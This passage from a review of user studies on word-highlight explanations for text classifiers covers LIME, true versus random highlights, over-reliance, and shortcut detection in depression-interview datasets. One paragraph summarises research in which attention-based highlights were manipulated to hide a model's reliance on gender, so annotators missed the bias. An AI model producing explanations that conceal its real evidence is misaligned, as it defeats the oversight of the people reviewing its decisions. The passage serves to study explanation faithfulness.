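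In one case, LIME's explanation gave no sign that changing three words would reverse the model's prediction. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. LIME's five words for the original sentence included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the baseline was 0.91. Seven of 13 participants predicted the reversal after seeing explanations of various kinds.

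Participants did not make more correct predictions with the explanations they rated higher. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. Most participants in every group called the highlights helpful, but highlights from SHAP and from BERTSum, a summarising model, did not improve performance.

Mayne and colleagues report more encouraging results, but they used prose explanations with language models as the readers, so their results can't establish that highlighted words help people.

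### Believing that a classifier is improving

People can also misjudge a classifier's overall accuracy when they recognise its individual errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) trained a Naive Bayes classifier to decide whether a passage came from a computer science or a history textbook. The display highlighted the five words that had contributed most. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages and, after each round, estimated the classifier's accuracy, which was always 80%.

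Among 144 crowdworkers, the average estimate rose after each round. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 94 students, varying the order of the passages, and the estimate was again higher after the third round than after the first. The results exclude anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the errors, so most participants came to rate the classifier more highly even though they had seen it fail.

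Some participants could correct labels or edit the list of highlighted words. The researchers told them that the classifier would learn from this feedback, but it never changed. Estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an improvement, so the false belief that the classifier was learning can't explain the rise. Some participants may have been revising a first guess that was too low.

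Honeycutt and colleagues found the opposite trend in a similar experiment on detecting faces in photographs, where estimates fell from round to round. They suggest that a misplaced box around a face is clearly wrong, whereas people can disagree about which five words best identify a topic. Users of the text classifier may gradually have come to accept that the words it highlighted were the ones that mattered. Consistent with this explanation, the students' ratings of the highlighted words also rose. But every group in the text experiments saw highlights, so the results can't show that the highlights caused the rise.

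### True, random and misleading highlights

Few experiments on text have varied faithfulness. The most direct one is reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). Participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classified them again with a classifier's predictions on screen. The display highlighted the four most decisive words in each tweet, four random words or none. To check that the two kinds of highlights differed in faithfulness, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The predictions stayed the same at least 97% of the time with the decisive words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

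After excluding invalid responses, the researchers had data from 286 people. The last column shows how often participants changed a right answer to match a wrong prediction when they had the chance:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Average stated trust | Changes to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | true | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | true | 2.6 | 12% |
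| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |

When the 76% classifier was shown with random highlights, people trusted it less and felt they understood it less well, so they apparently noticed something was wrong. People said they trusted the 97% classifier equally with true and random highlights. The 76% classifier's visible mistakes may have made people examine its highlights more critically. People had little trust in a third classifier, which was right only 3% of the time, whichever display they saw.

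The results for the 97% classifier also show that a trust questionnaire can mislead about behaviour. People who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow a wrong prediction. Those who saw true highlights followed wrong predictions most often, so a faithful explanation can increase over-reliance. The size of the effect is uncertain because each participant had only about one chance to follow a wrong prediction from this classifier, and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

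Lai and Tan also tried random highlights on the hotel reviews. Participants agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with the true ones. The difference was significant, so the true weights did convey something. But agreement was also significantly higher with random highlights than with the label alone.

Highlights that look sensible but hide the real evidence are more dangerous than random highlights, which are relatively easy to spot because they often fall on irrelevant words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports a test with three models that all relied on a person's gender and were about 96% accurate. Annotators looked at highlights from the models' attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had in 66% of cases with ordinary attention, but never with the two kinds of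 attention that the researchers had manipulated to hide the gender words. The annotators rated one of the manipulated versions almost as trustworthy as the original.

Highlights can also help readers without being faithful to any model. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez et al., 2019) used highlights of varying quality, from people and algorithms, to help crowdworkers classify documents. According to the summary in *HoT* (2025), good highlights saved time and effort, while poor ones made people less accurate. The effect depended on whether the highlights marked passages relevant to the question.

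### Finding shortcuts

Highlights have helped researchers explain a shortcut they already suspected. *DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset of interviews used to detect depression. The interviewer was Ellie, an animated character that a person controlled from another room. Several research groups had reported better results when their models read Ellie's questions as well as the participants' answers. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the questions revealed the diagnosis.

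The researchers trained models separately on the participants' answers and on the questions from Ellie, the interviewer, and tested them on 35 interviews. A version of BERT for long texts had an F1 score of 0.72 using the answers and 0.84 using the questions. A graph-based network scored 0.85 using the answers and 0.88 using the questions. It also gives every word a probability of depression, so the researchers could colour each part of an interview by its share of words associated with depression.

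The highlighting was scattered across the interviews in the answers, but in the questions from Ellie, the interviewer, it was concentrated in a stretch after the halfway point, where she asked about past mental health problems. In one example, the model used only four questions, and "have you been diagnosed with depression" was not among them. Ellie might ask anyone that, but a "yes" led her to ask particular follow-up questions, which the model had learned to recognise. The BERT model reached an F1 of 0.84 using only the second half of Ellie's questions, compared with 0.60 using only the first half.

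*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in two more datasets. On Italian interviews, the BERT model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On separate test interviews from the Ellie dataset, however, the same kind of model scored lower from the questions (0.53) than from the answers (0.68).

In the Ellie study, comparing the speakers revealed a problem, and the colours helped locate it. The colours alone might not have revealed it. Watawana and colleagues found that the models focused on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy?", which many clinicians would accept as relevant to depression. The highlight was faithful and plausible, but the model was using the interviewer's reaction to an earlier answer instead of the participant's language.

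In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted shortcuts and tested three types of explanation, including attributions. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model was using a shortcut when it wasn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare methods on that ability. Even if a method can reveal a shortcut, a person may still overlook it in the display.

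A suspicious word such as "Spielberg" is easier to see than the blurred background in the image example. But text classifiers can also use properties that have no location in the text, such as the word count in Chiu's system. A developer would have to think of these properties and test for them separately.

### Speed and evidence from real work

Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. The Snapchat experiment involved professional moderators, but its highlights didn't come from a classifier. *BiasX* (2023), another experiment on judging toxic posts, tested written explanations rather than highlights. Field trials in which moderators or clinicians use a classifier's own highlights in their daily work seem to be rare.

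The effect of highlights on speed probably depends on how much reading they save. In *HoT*, users checked language models' answers to questions in an average of 47 seconds with highlights and 62 seconds without, but highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was correct. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, highlights nearly doubled the time per decision, from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds for tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds for crowdworkers. The tutors' replies were probably short enough to read in full, so the highlights gave people something extra to examine.

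A clinician searching a long hospital record could save much more time, but only by skipping some of the text. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the risk with a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. If the display highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and accept the wrong label. Of the participants who described how they used the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster and 17 to check the AI's reasoning.
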